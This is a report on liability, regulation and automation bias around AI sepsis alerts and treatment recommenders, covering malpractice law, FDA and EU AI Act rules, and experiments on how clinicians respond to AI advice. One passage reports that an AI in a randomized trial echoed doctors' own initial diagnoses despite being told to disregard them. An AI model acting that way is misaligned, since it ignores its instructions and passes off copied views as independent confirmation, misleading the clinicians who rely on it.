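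According to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American law traditionally judges a doctor by the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and some states now use the standard of a "reasonable physician". Jurors often have to choose between experts hired by the two sides. Only a fraction of lawsuits reach a jury, but expectations about what a jury would decide influence settlements.

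Under either standard, doctors have a lot of freedom in how much fluid to give, because they disagree so widely that some respected doctors would defend almost any moderate dose. A doctor is much more exposed to liability if she never examined the patient, missed heart failure recorded in the chart, or can give no reason for the dose except that the software recommended it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement doesn't bind judges, but courts have widely cited the group's earlier ones, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the new statement to medicine. A clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't supervise its output, risks a finding of negligence. Failing to use a good tool might also be negligent,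 for example if a radiologist declines software that is effective at finding tumours.

Berz argues that doctors should not be obliged to follow software just because it is more accurate on average. Berz would impose that duty only if regulators have approved the system, an authoritative body has endorsed its use, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. Sepsis alerts would mostly fail this test, since the 2026 guideline panel endorsed no particular system. Berz would also protect a doctor who follows an endorsed system within its intended use. But if the stakes are high and the software gives no discernible reason for its output, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further.

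These are arguments about what courts should do. NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools, so anyone assessing a sepsis algorithm has to reason from general principles. However, Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims where AI may have played a part. *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk*, by the law firm Kennedys, also mentions claims against NHS trusts over alleged AI failures.

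Causation is hard to prove in sepsis because many patients die despite good care. Suppose that 40% of patients like this one die after the wrong treatment and 30% after the right one. Of every 40 who die after the wrong treatment, about 30 would have died anyway, so the chance that the error caused any one death is one in four. A court that requires more than an even chance would reject the claim, even though the error causes ten extra deaths per hundred patients. On these simple assumptions, an error has to more than double the risk of death for a claim to succeed under this test. English courts can sometimes accept instead that an error made a material contribution to the damage, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why that approach shouldn't apply to AI.

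### Claims against the hospital and the software maker

A hospital can be liable for its staff's negligence (vicarious liability). It can also be negligent in its own right, for example by failing to train people to use an alert. In England, it also owes patients a duty that it can't hand over to a contractor. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can complicate a claim against the hospital for their actions.

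Suing the company that made the software is usually much harder. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries caused by a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co think a chatbot may not count as a product, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might. By that reasoning, the Act probably wouldn't cover a sepsis model in an electronic record system but might cover the same model built into an infusion pump.

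Even if the software counts as a product, the patient must prove that it was defective, and an error alone doesn't prove that. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes two hypothetical systems that each identify 97% of patients with a certain cancer but miss different people. Each will sometimes be wrong where the other is right, but neither is defective. A defect is even harder to prove in a sepsis alert, because its maker never promised that most alerts would be correct.

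Lawton and colleagues list further obstacles to suing the manufacturer. Courts assess a product's safety as of the date of supply, so later updates don't fit the Act well, and the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. When a hospital retrains Epic's model on its own records, the manufacturer can say that the hospital changed the product. Some jurisdictions, including most American states, also treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary" between the product and the patient, so having a human in the loop may protect the manufacturer in court.

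A clinician or hospital that compensates the patient can try to recover some of the money from the maker, but faces many of the same obstacles, and the purchase contract may exclude such claims. NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation than the developer. It advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use and why staff followed or overrode it. Those records matter for sepsis scores that change every 15 minutes. Berz argues that if a hospital had a duty to keep records and didn't, a judge may view the patient's evidence more favourably. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach to the evidence of a ship's worker whose employer had failed to take the required noise measurements.

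### One order, four outcomes

The 75 kg woman with heart failure from the earlier example now has low blood pressure and a high lactate. A recommender proposes 2,250 mL of fluid, and her doctor either orders that amount or gives 1,000 mL. Suppose, unrealistically, that experts later agree on which volume was right. There are then four possible cases, since the doctor could have given either volume and either could have been right, and she is harmed in all of them.

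| Advice | Doctor's response | Harm | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows it | Fluid fills her lungs and she needs a ventilator | Doctor and hospital; the maker in theory |
| Wrong | Rejects it | She dies of the infection despite the correct dose | Nobody, if the doctor recorded her reasons |
| Right | Rejects it | Too little fluid, and her kidneys fail | Doctor and hospital |
| Right | Follows it | Fluid fills her lungs, a known risk worth taking | Nobody |

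When the doctor follows wrong advice, her liability depends mostly on whether she considered the patient's heart failure. If she did and still judged that the patient needed the full volume, she has a good defence because the guideline recommends 30 mL/kg. Following the software's advice is no defence if she never looked at the chart. The hospital could also be liable if it filled in the dose in advance or left her no time to think.

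When a clinician rejects correct advice, the patient's lawyers can show the jury that the system recommended the right treatment. Her best protection is a note written at the time explaining her reasons, for example that she feared the extra fluid would overload a weak heart. A responsible body of doctors might well have made the same decision, in which case the claim fails even though the software was right.

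If a clinician correctly rejects the system's advice and the patient is harmed, the family might still sue and cite the recommendation as proof that she gave too little treatment. They should lose, but she would have to defend herself, which she wouldn't need to do if the hospital had never installed the software.

In one version of the first case, the error was so small that nobody could have noticed it. The doctor then acted reasonably, and the claim against her fails. The hospital may have acted reasonably too, and the claim against the maker faces all the obstacles above. If those claims also fail, the patient gets nothing. Holm and colleagues expect this to become more common as software improves, because it is hard to call a doctor negligent for trusting a system that is usually better than she is. Lawton and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, but protecting clinicians from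 blame leaves more patients without compensation unless somebody else pays.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Tobia and colleagues tested how the public judges a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice. In March 2020, they asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

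In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with German doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' views matter more there than the public's. Higher scores mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

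| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(For German doctors who judged the acceptance of non-standard advice, the paper prints 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

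All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to provide standard care. When the advice was non-standard, accepting it was no riskier than rejecting it, even though rejecting it meant giving the usual treatment. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

Most sepsis protocols recommend standard care, so a clinician who declines to give 30 mL/kg of fluid after an alert resembles the doctor whom the mock jurors judged most harshly, who went against both the software and usual practice. A system that recommends an unusual dose is more like the one that gave non-standard advice, where the doctor's choice made less difference to the jurors' ratings.

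Other experiments asked people to judge a radiologist who missed an abnormality. In a study of more than 1,300 people, participants judged the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says this could be worse for the radiologist than missing the abnormality without AI. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the AI was wrong, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. A doctor who had dismissed a correct sepsis alert would presumably want the jury to know how many of that hospital's alerts were false.

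The order of work can also affect how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the warning. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. A doctor who records her own assessment before opening the sepsis alert might gain similar protection, but nobody has tested this.

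Participants in these experiments read short summaries on their own, with no cross-examination or discussion among jurors. Their ratings are not verdicts, and most of the averages were on the reasonable side of the scale. Even so, doctors who expect juries to think this way have a reason to defer to the system. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then face extra tests and anxiety. In sepsis, they could also receive unnecessary antibiotics or too much fluid.

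### Other ways to share the cost

British lawyers disagree about whether the law needs to change. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors facing claims, called for reform in June 2026, and the health department told the GPs' magazine Pulse that it would review the recommendations. *AI in the NHS*, by the law firm JMW, argues that such fears are misplaced because clinicians must use their professional judgement to verify any treatment plan a tool suggests. That argument is fair when the clinician can check the relevant facts, such as whether a patient has a dialysis catheter, but poor when no one can verify the suggested dose.

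Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal from Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared insurance pool. Insurers would set contributions by risk, so a company whose software caused more harm could pay more. Someone would still have to work out how much harm each product caused, which is very difficult in sepsis.

Another option is to make the hospital liable without requiring proof that an individual was at fault. The hospital chooses the software, sets the threshold, writes the protocol and decides how many patients each doctor has. It also keeps the logs and can negotiate an indemnity from the maker. In the NHS, public schemes already pay compensation, so the main change would be that a patient could win a claim without proving that a particular doctor or nurse was negligent. But a hospital that bears all the risk might abandon a useful alert, or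 impose stricter rules on its staff to protect itself.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, wants to make manufacturers easier to sue. Its proposals in *Product liability* are open for consultation until 14 January 2027. They would count software and AI systems as products, however the maker supplies them, and clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies one. In cases with exceptional problems of evidence, a court could presume a defect unless the maker disproved it. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. For sepsis software, the presumption could matter more than the wider definition of a product, because few patients could afford to prove what went wrong inside a model.

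Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation, under which the patient only has to show that the treatment had an unexpected and harmful outcome. New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for personal injuries since 1974. Injured patients can't sue for damages, but they can claim from a public fund, whose staff collect the evidence. Patients had to demonstrate a medical error from 1992 until 2005, when the country dropped that requirement. More people now receive compensation, and the cost has risen. Critics also argue that no-fault schemes weaken the deterrent against careless treatment.

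Sepsis would be difficult for a no-fault compensation scheme to handle because bad outcomes are often expected. New Zealand's scheme excludes injuries that are an ordinary consequence of treatment, given the patient's underlying health. Fluid in the lungs of a woman with heart failure might count as ordinary after IV fluids. If an alert never fired and the patient died of septic shock, the fund's staff would have to judge whether earlier treatment would have saved her, and much of the argument about causation would remain.

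A fund would still have an advantage over separate lawsuits, because its investigators would see claims from many hospitals that use the same model and might recognise a fault that no single family's lawyers could prove. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could take over patients' rights to recover money from the software's maker.

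## What do regulators require the clinician to be able to do?

Regulators act before patients are harmed, by deciding which software can be sold and what it must let clinicians do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. American law exempts some decision support software from that oversight, but only if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Sepsis alerts don't qualify, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to check them.

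### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
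3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails any one of these is still a device, and its maker usually needs FDA's permission to sell it.

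Some sepsis software fails the first criterion. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but a series of readings as a pattern, and its examples of patterns include hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements. A treatment recommender that used continuous readings from an intensive care monitor would therefore be a device, even if doctors could easily check its recommendations.

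The fourth criterion bears most directly on who decides. FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the software display the relevant facts for each patient and point out any that are missing or look wrong. A doctor could then see, for example, that the developers tested the model on very few dialysis patients, or that today's blood count hasn't arrived.

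Reviewing the basis in this sense is much easier than finding out whether the recommendation is right. The AI Clinician's developers could describe their data, method and test results in plain language, and a doctor could read it all without discovering that four-hour averages had mixed up the order of a drug and its effect. One of FDA's examples of software that fails the criterion is a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the test data or the main variables behind each recommendation. The maker could fix all of these faults by publishing more information.

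The criterion also depends on what the maker intends rather than on what clinicians do, so exempt software doesn't become a device when a doctor approves a non-urgent recommendation in four seconds.

### Automation bias and urgency

According to the FDA, automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user doesn't have time to consider other information. For that reason, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion.

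Lawyers disagreed about whether FDA had kept this position. The agency replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington saw no fundamental shift. But according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, FDA was relaxing its positions on both urgency and automation bias so that more software would escape regulation. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, on the same site, said that software for time-critical decisions remained a device.

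The second reading is correct. FDA no longer counts urgency against software under the third criterion, but urgency still counts under the fourth, and software has to meet all four. The National Law Review questioned whether a remaining mention of urgency under the third criterion in the January text was an oversight. It probably was, since FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction deleting a reference to time-critical decisions. FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis," and alerts a professional.

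### One recommendation instead of several

FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. Under the third criterion, software has to inform a professional's judgement without directing it, which normally means offering a list of options. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

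This makes little difference to urgent sepsis software, which fails the fourth criterion anyway. Even if the decisions weren't urgent, a developer of software that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses could rarely claim that only one option was appropriate, because critical care physicians differ widely over how to treat the same patient. The National Law Review points out that FDA hasn't explained how it will judge such claims.

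The table shows how FDA treats five examples that resemble parts of sepsis care. Software in the first two rows is exempt only if it also meets the fourth criterion.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Groups standard orders for patients entering critical care | Exempt |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids, based on a daily blood panel | Exempt |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | No enforcement, if only that option is appropriate |
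| Detects sepsis from the patient's record and alerts staff | Device |
| Detects deterioration from hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and alerts staff | Device |

FDA makes a similar distinction for heart disease. It is lenient towards software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but not if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Both sepsis products that FDA has authorised predict sepsis within 24 hours.

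The order sets in the first row could matter more to a patient than the alert. In the earlier example of the 75 kg woman with heart failure, the alert only warned of sepsis, while the order set contained the 2,250 mL of fluid. FDA might decide that sepsis treatment is too urgent for an order set to be exempt, but none of its examples covers a dose prefilled by the hospital. A hospital rule requiring nurses to start the order set after an alert isn't software.

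### The authorised products

In late May 2026, the database entry *FDA Product Code SAK* listed two products in FDA's class for sepsis prediction software, the first from Prenosis and the second from Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | April 2024 | April 2026 |
| Intended patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and an order for a blood culture | Adults in emergency or acute hospital care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
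| Data used | Up to 22 measurements | 115 items from the record |
| Output | One score and a risk category | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag at any time during the stay |
| What the clinician must add | Other laboratory findings and clinical assessment | Clinical assessment and other laboratory data |

A clinician orders ImmunoScore like a laboratory test and receives a single result. The maker does not intend it as an alarm. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces FDA's summary of its decision, reports that in a study at three hospitals, sepsis was present or developed within a day in 3% of patients in the low-risk category, 13% in the medium, 37% in the high and 70% in the very high. These differences are large enough to help a doctor, but the score often confirms sepsis instead of predicting it. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had it before the result was available.

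The screen gives the clinician some help in checking the result by listing the measurements that raised or lowered the score and those that were unavailable. If essential results haven't arrived after three and a half hours, it displays "No Result", so staff can't mistake a missing score for a low one. The FDA was still concerned about seven patients with sepsis whom the software had rated low-risk, since such a rating could delay treatment. None of them died in hospital, and one went to intensive care within a day.

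Bayesian Health's product requires more of clinicians because it monitors everyone. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that the product is the first AI device with FDA clearance to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it. FDA (2026) describes a study of 7,732 hospital visits in which the software flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours before or after onset. The lower end of the margin of error was 74.2%, which missed the target of more than 80%. FDA cleared the product anyway based on the evidence as a whole, including how often individual flags were right.

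Only 11.7% of the flags were correct, so clinicians would have to reject seven or eight for every one they should act on. The software's inputs also include medications and consultation orders, which can reflect that a doctor already suspects sepsis, as they did in Epic's first model. The FDA's summary does not report accuracy separately for the period before a doctor's first order.

Under the intended-use statements for both products, clinicians should not use the output as the "sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. This is weaker than the condition for exempt software, which is that clinicians must not rely *primarily* on the recommendation. A nurse who looks at a patient for ten seconds and then follows the flag has not used it as the sole basis. The law therefore requires the most independent judgement from clinicians when they have time for it. For more urgent decisions,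 FDA tests the product more thoroughly and requires less of the clinician.

Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's model, but it is not one of the two products in the class. MedTech Dive reported in 2022 that FDA had not cleared it. The model closely resembles the example of a sepsis device in FDA's guidance, but that guidance is not legally binding.

### How FDA deals with over-reliance

When it authorised ImmunoScore, FDA (2024) set conditions for all later products of the same type. It listed over-reliance among the risks, alongside algorithm failure and poor data. The safeguards it listed against algorithm failure include clinical testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The only ones it listed against over-reliance are labelling, an on-screen explanation, and a human factors assessment, which tests whether the intended users can operate the product safely and interpret its results.

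Bayesian Health carried out such an assessment, which covered comprehension and usability according to FDA's summary, but the summary gives no figures. A test like this can show that a nurse knows a flag isn't a diagnosis, but not how she will respond to a flag during a night shift, after seeing hundreds of others, when hospital protocol is to start fluid.

FDA requires more of software that recommends fluid. In 2020 it authorised an Edwards Lifesciences product that predicts whether a patient's circulation will respond to fluid, and the Federal Register (2024) sets out the rule for products of this type. They are "open loop", meaning that the software recommends treatment and a person has to carry it out. FDA warned that over-reliance could lead to wrong or missed treatment and to fluid overload. Makers must build in safeguards against overload, and their clinical tests must examine how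 the recommendations, the treatment given and the patient's predicted response are related.

This rule is the closest precedent for a system that recommends sepsis treatment, though it isn't specific to sepsis and doesn't cover vasopressors. It requires makers to study what happens between the recommendation and the patient, but it doesn't limit how often clinicians may follow bad advice.

### Human oversight in the European Union

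The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. European device rules generally require this assessment for software that guides diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert or treatment recommender would normally be high-risk.

Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists the abilities the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate, and what each might mean for a sepsis alert.

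| The overseer must be able to | On a hospital ward |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that most flags are false, and notice if blood results stop reaching the software |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a flag, or the lack of one, can colour a first impression |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 20 may not mean a 20% risk |
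| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Close the alert or cancel the orders it started |
| Interrupt the system | Switch the alerts off if they become unmanageable |

Awareness alone offers limited protection, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained doctors in the chatbot trial. The right to override is more useful, and Article 26 supports it by requiring the hospital to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions say to combine the flag with a clinical assessment, a protocol that starts two litres of fluid before anyone has examined the patient would probably breach Article 26.

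The Act might not have helped Melissa Beebe, the nurse who said she needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis protocol. A hospital could name the doctor as the overseer and leave the nurse without authority, even though the nurse might be closer to the patient.

None of these duties applies to sepsis devices yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 to comply. This category includes most AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality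 management. Makers therefore have no official standard for effective oversight.

The duties could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the EU's member states and Parliament decided against this in May 2026. But the final regulation lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where industry-specific rules already contain similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

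### Why regulators seldom test what clinicians do

The maker has to monitor the software's accuracy after sale, but accuracy does not reflect what a hospital does after a flag. Suppose two American hospitals install Bayesian Health's product and have the same mix of patients as in its study. At one, a nurse examines each flagged patient and calls a doctor if she is worried. At the other, a protocol requires 30 mL/kg of fluid after every flag. In the study, the software flagged 784 visits by patients who did not have sepsis. The second hospital would give fluid at every such visit, while the first might do so at very few. The software would be equally accurate at both.

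The second hospital would also be ignoring the intended-use statement, but FDA has little power to stop it. American law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on patients as they see fit. States license doctors and nurses, and courts judge their mistakes. The EU is similarly limited, because its treaties leave member states responsible for organising and delivering medical care. The AI Act goes further than American device law by placing duties on hospitals, but it requires only that the overseer be *able* to reject bad advice.

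These limits are reasonable. Doctors often have to use a product in ways its maker never tested, and a regulator can't judge from a distance whether a particular patient needed another litre of fluid. A maker doesn't control a hospital's nurse staffing or protocols, so it would be unfair to withdraw a good product because one hospital misused it. The FDA also has to decide before a product is widely used, when nobody can know what habits staff will form.

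These reasons justify leaving individual treatment decisions to clinicians, but they are much weaker reasons for not collecting data on what clinicians do. FDA already requires makers of sepsis software to monitor its performance after sale, and hospital systems can log how clinicians respond to its flags, as they did with TREWS. A maker could report how often staff acted on false flags without telling any doctor how to treat a patient.

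## What helps clinicians keep the decision, and should they always keep it?

Regulators leave bedside practice largely to hospitals, so hospitals have to protect their clinicians' judgement. A remedy helps only if it supplies what the clinician lacks, whether that is the authority to refuse an order or the ability to recognise that a dose is wrong. A course on automation bias, for example, does little for a nurse who isn't allowed to refuse. The table lists five remedies.

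| Remedy | What it should restore | Evidence in sepsis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | Independent judgement | Doctors did this in the simulated ward, but without a comparison group | Clinicians reject more good advice |
| Withhold doubtful advice | Attention to the patient's own facts | COMPOSER does this, but its studies did not isolate the effect | Missed cases |
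| Practise with wrong advice | Competence | Recommended but untested | Staff time, and possibly too much distrust |
| Allow refusal without penalty | Authority | Interviews and nurses' own accounts | Clinicians refuse some correct alerts |
| Audit the decisions | Knowledge of which condition is missing | The TREWS researchers measured parts of it | Many hours of chart review |

### Recording a view before seeing the advice

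A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online volunteers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One group had to ask for the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third had to answer before seeing it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and its explanation at once, but they didn't eliminate it. The volunteers gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

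These designs may make people more sceptical of advice without helping them judge whether it is right. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions, which cancelled the gain from accepting fewer wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence.

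The same trade-off appeared among specialists. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The results below are for the findings on which experts usually agree.

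| | Saw the AI at once | Recorded a view first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The group was too small for these differences to be reliable, but they are what one would expect if recording a view simply weakens the AI's influence. Radiologists who had recorded a view kept the decision but got little use out of the advice. They changed their answer in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases.

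The radiologists took no longer when they recorded their own view first. But when Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders among 70 doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, those who followed the instructions spent about a minute and a half more on each case when they answered first. The trial also found that the AI was copying the doctors. In a sample of cases, its suggestions included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it hadn't been given them and 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to disregard them. A doctor should therefore record her view where the software can't read it. Otherwise its agreement is little evidence that she is right, as with the first Epic model, whose output partly reflected doctors' own orders.

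For sepsis, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that clinicians make a first assessment without the software, but they didn't test this. The approach would suit a treatment recommender, since the doctor already knows she has to choose a dose. An alert is harder to delay because its purpose is to draw attention to a patient nobody is thinking about. A hospital could still have the alert show the nurse only the patient's name, then reveal the risk score after she has entered a quick judgement of how ill the patient looks.

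### Withholding doubtful advice

Another approach is selective prediction, where the software shows its answer only when the answer is likely to help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians respond when the software withholds its answer. Developers usually assume that clinicians then behave as they would without any AI.

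The 259 clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, several of these or none. Each clinician treated three patients unaided and six with a model that rated the likelihood of each condition. For three of those six, at least one rating was potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group saw every rating, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. Everyone in the second group first had to confirm that they understood this message to mean neither yes nor no.

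The table covers only the conditions for which the model's rating was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition whom clinicians treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition whom clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. For every 100 patients who needed a particular treatment, clinicians left about 11 more untreated than they did without AI. The margins of error are wide. The increase in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

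Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed it was present. Others may have focused on the conditions the screen still rated. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support, but by only 2 among those who had. Familiarity may help, but the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

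The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong rating, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Software on a ward can only estimate which of its ratings are wrong, so its choice of which to hide would probably be less accurate.

This matters for COMPOSER, which withholds scores from patients unlike those in its training data. If nurses take a missing score as reassurance, staff may pay less attention to the patients the software is least able to assess. The screen could display "no score, examine the patient", but clinicians in the experiment undertreated patients despite an explicit message. A hospital would need to count missed sepsis cases among unscored patients to find out whether the wording worked.

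The software could instead show doubtful advice with a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a two-part warning that raised doctors' scores by 7.6 percentage points (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each of its recommendations, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. However, planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than a subtly wrong vasopressor dose, and three recommenders trained on the same hospital records could all make the same mistake.

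### Practising with wrong advice

The doctors in the first chatbot trial had been trained, but planted errors still misled them. A simulation might teach more than a lecture because clinicians would follow bad advice, see the result and work out what they missed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such exercises for sepsis teams, again without testing them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture with practice on a chatbot. A pilot with students can't show whether experienced nurses would make fewer mistakes on a ward.

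Exercises for sepsis alerts should concentrate on patients the software misses, because nurses already get plenty of practice with false alarms but seldom find out about missed cases. A trainer could present a confused, cold patient to whom the software has given a low score, or switch the software off for a session. Trainers should also include good advice and count how often trainees reject it, since otherwise trainees could get full marks by rejecting everything.

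A more basic limit on training clinicians to use treatment recommenders is that the trainers don't know the ideal fluid dose either. They can therefore only use clearly wrong doses as examples, and intensive care doctors already catch those most often.

### Refusing without penalty or permission

For *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, Düvel, Lampe and colleagues interviewed 19 intensive care doctors in Germany about an early version of a system that recommends antibiotics. The doctors saw the extra work of documenting and justifying why they departed from its advice as a barrier to using it. Younger doctors in particular tended to agree with the recommendations, although the researchers had warned all of the doctors that the system wasn't yet reliable.

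Gitau argues that the screen should make disagreement easy. A hospital could ask for the same one-line reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, or ask for no reason at the time and learn the reasons later from a sample of cases. Either approach would remove the incentive to agree just to avoid paperwork.

A nurse's right to refuse needs to be more specific than an instruction to use her judgement. A hospital could let her stop a sepsis order without waiting for approval, but require her to tell the doctor, who could reinstate it. If the patient then deteriorated, managers would ask whether she had examined him and had a sensible reason for her decision, as they would if she had followed the order and harmed him.

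A nurse who makes the decision should still be able to get help. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024), a small London study of the AI Clinician, found that staff often wanted a colleague's view when they disagreed with the software. Asking for advice is different from needing permission, because a nurse who needs permission can't stop a harmful infusion if nobody answers the phone.

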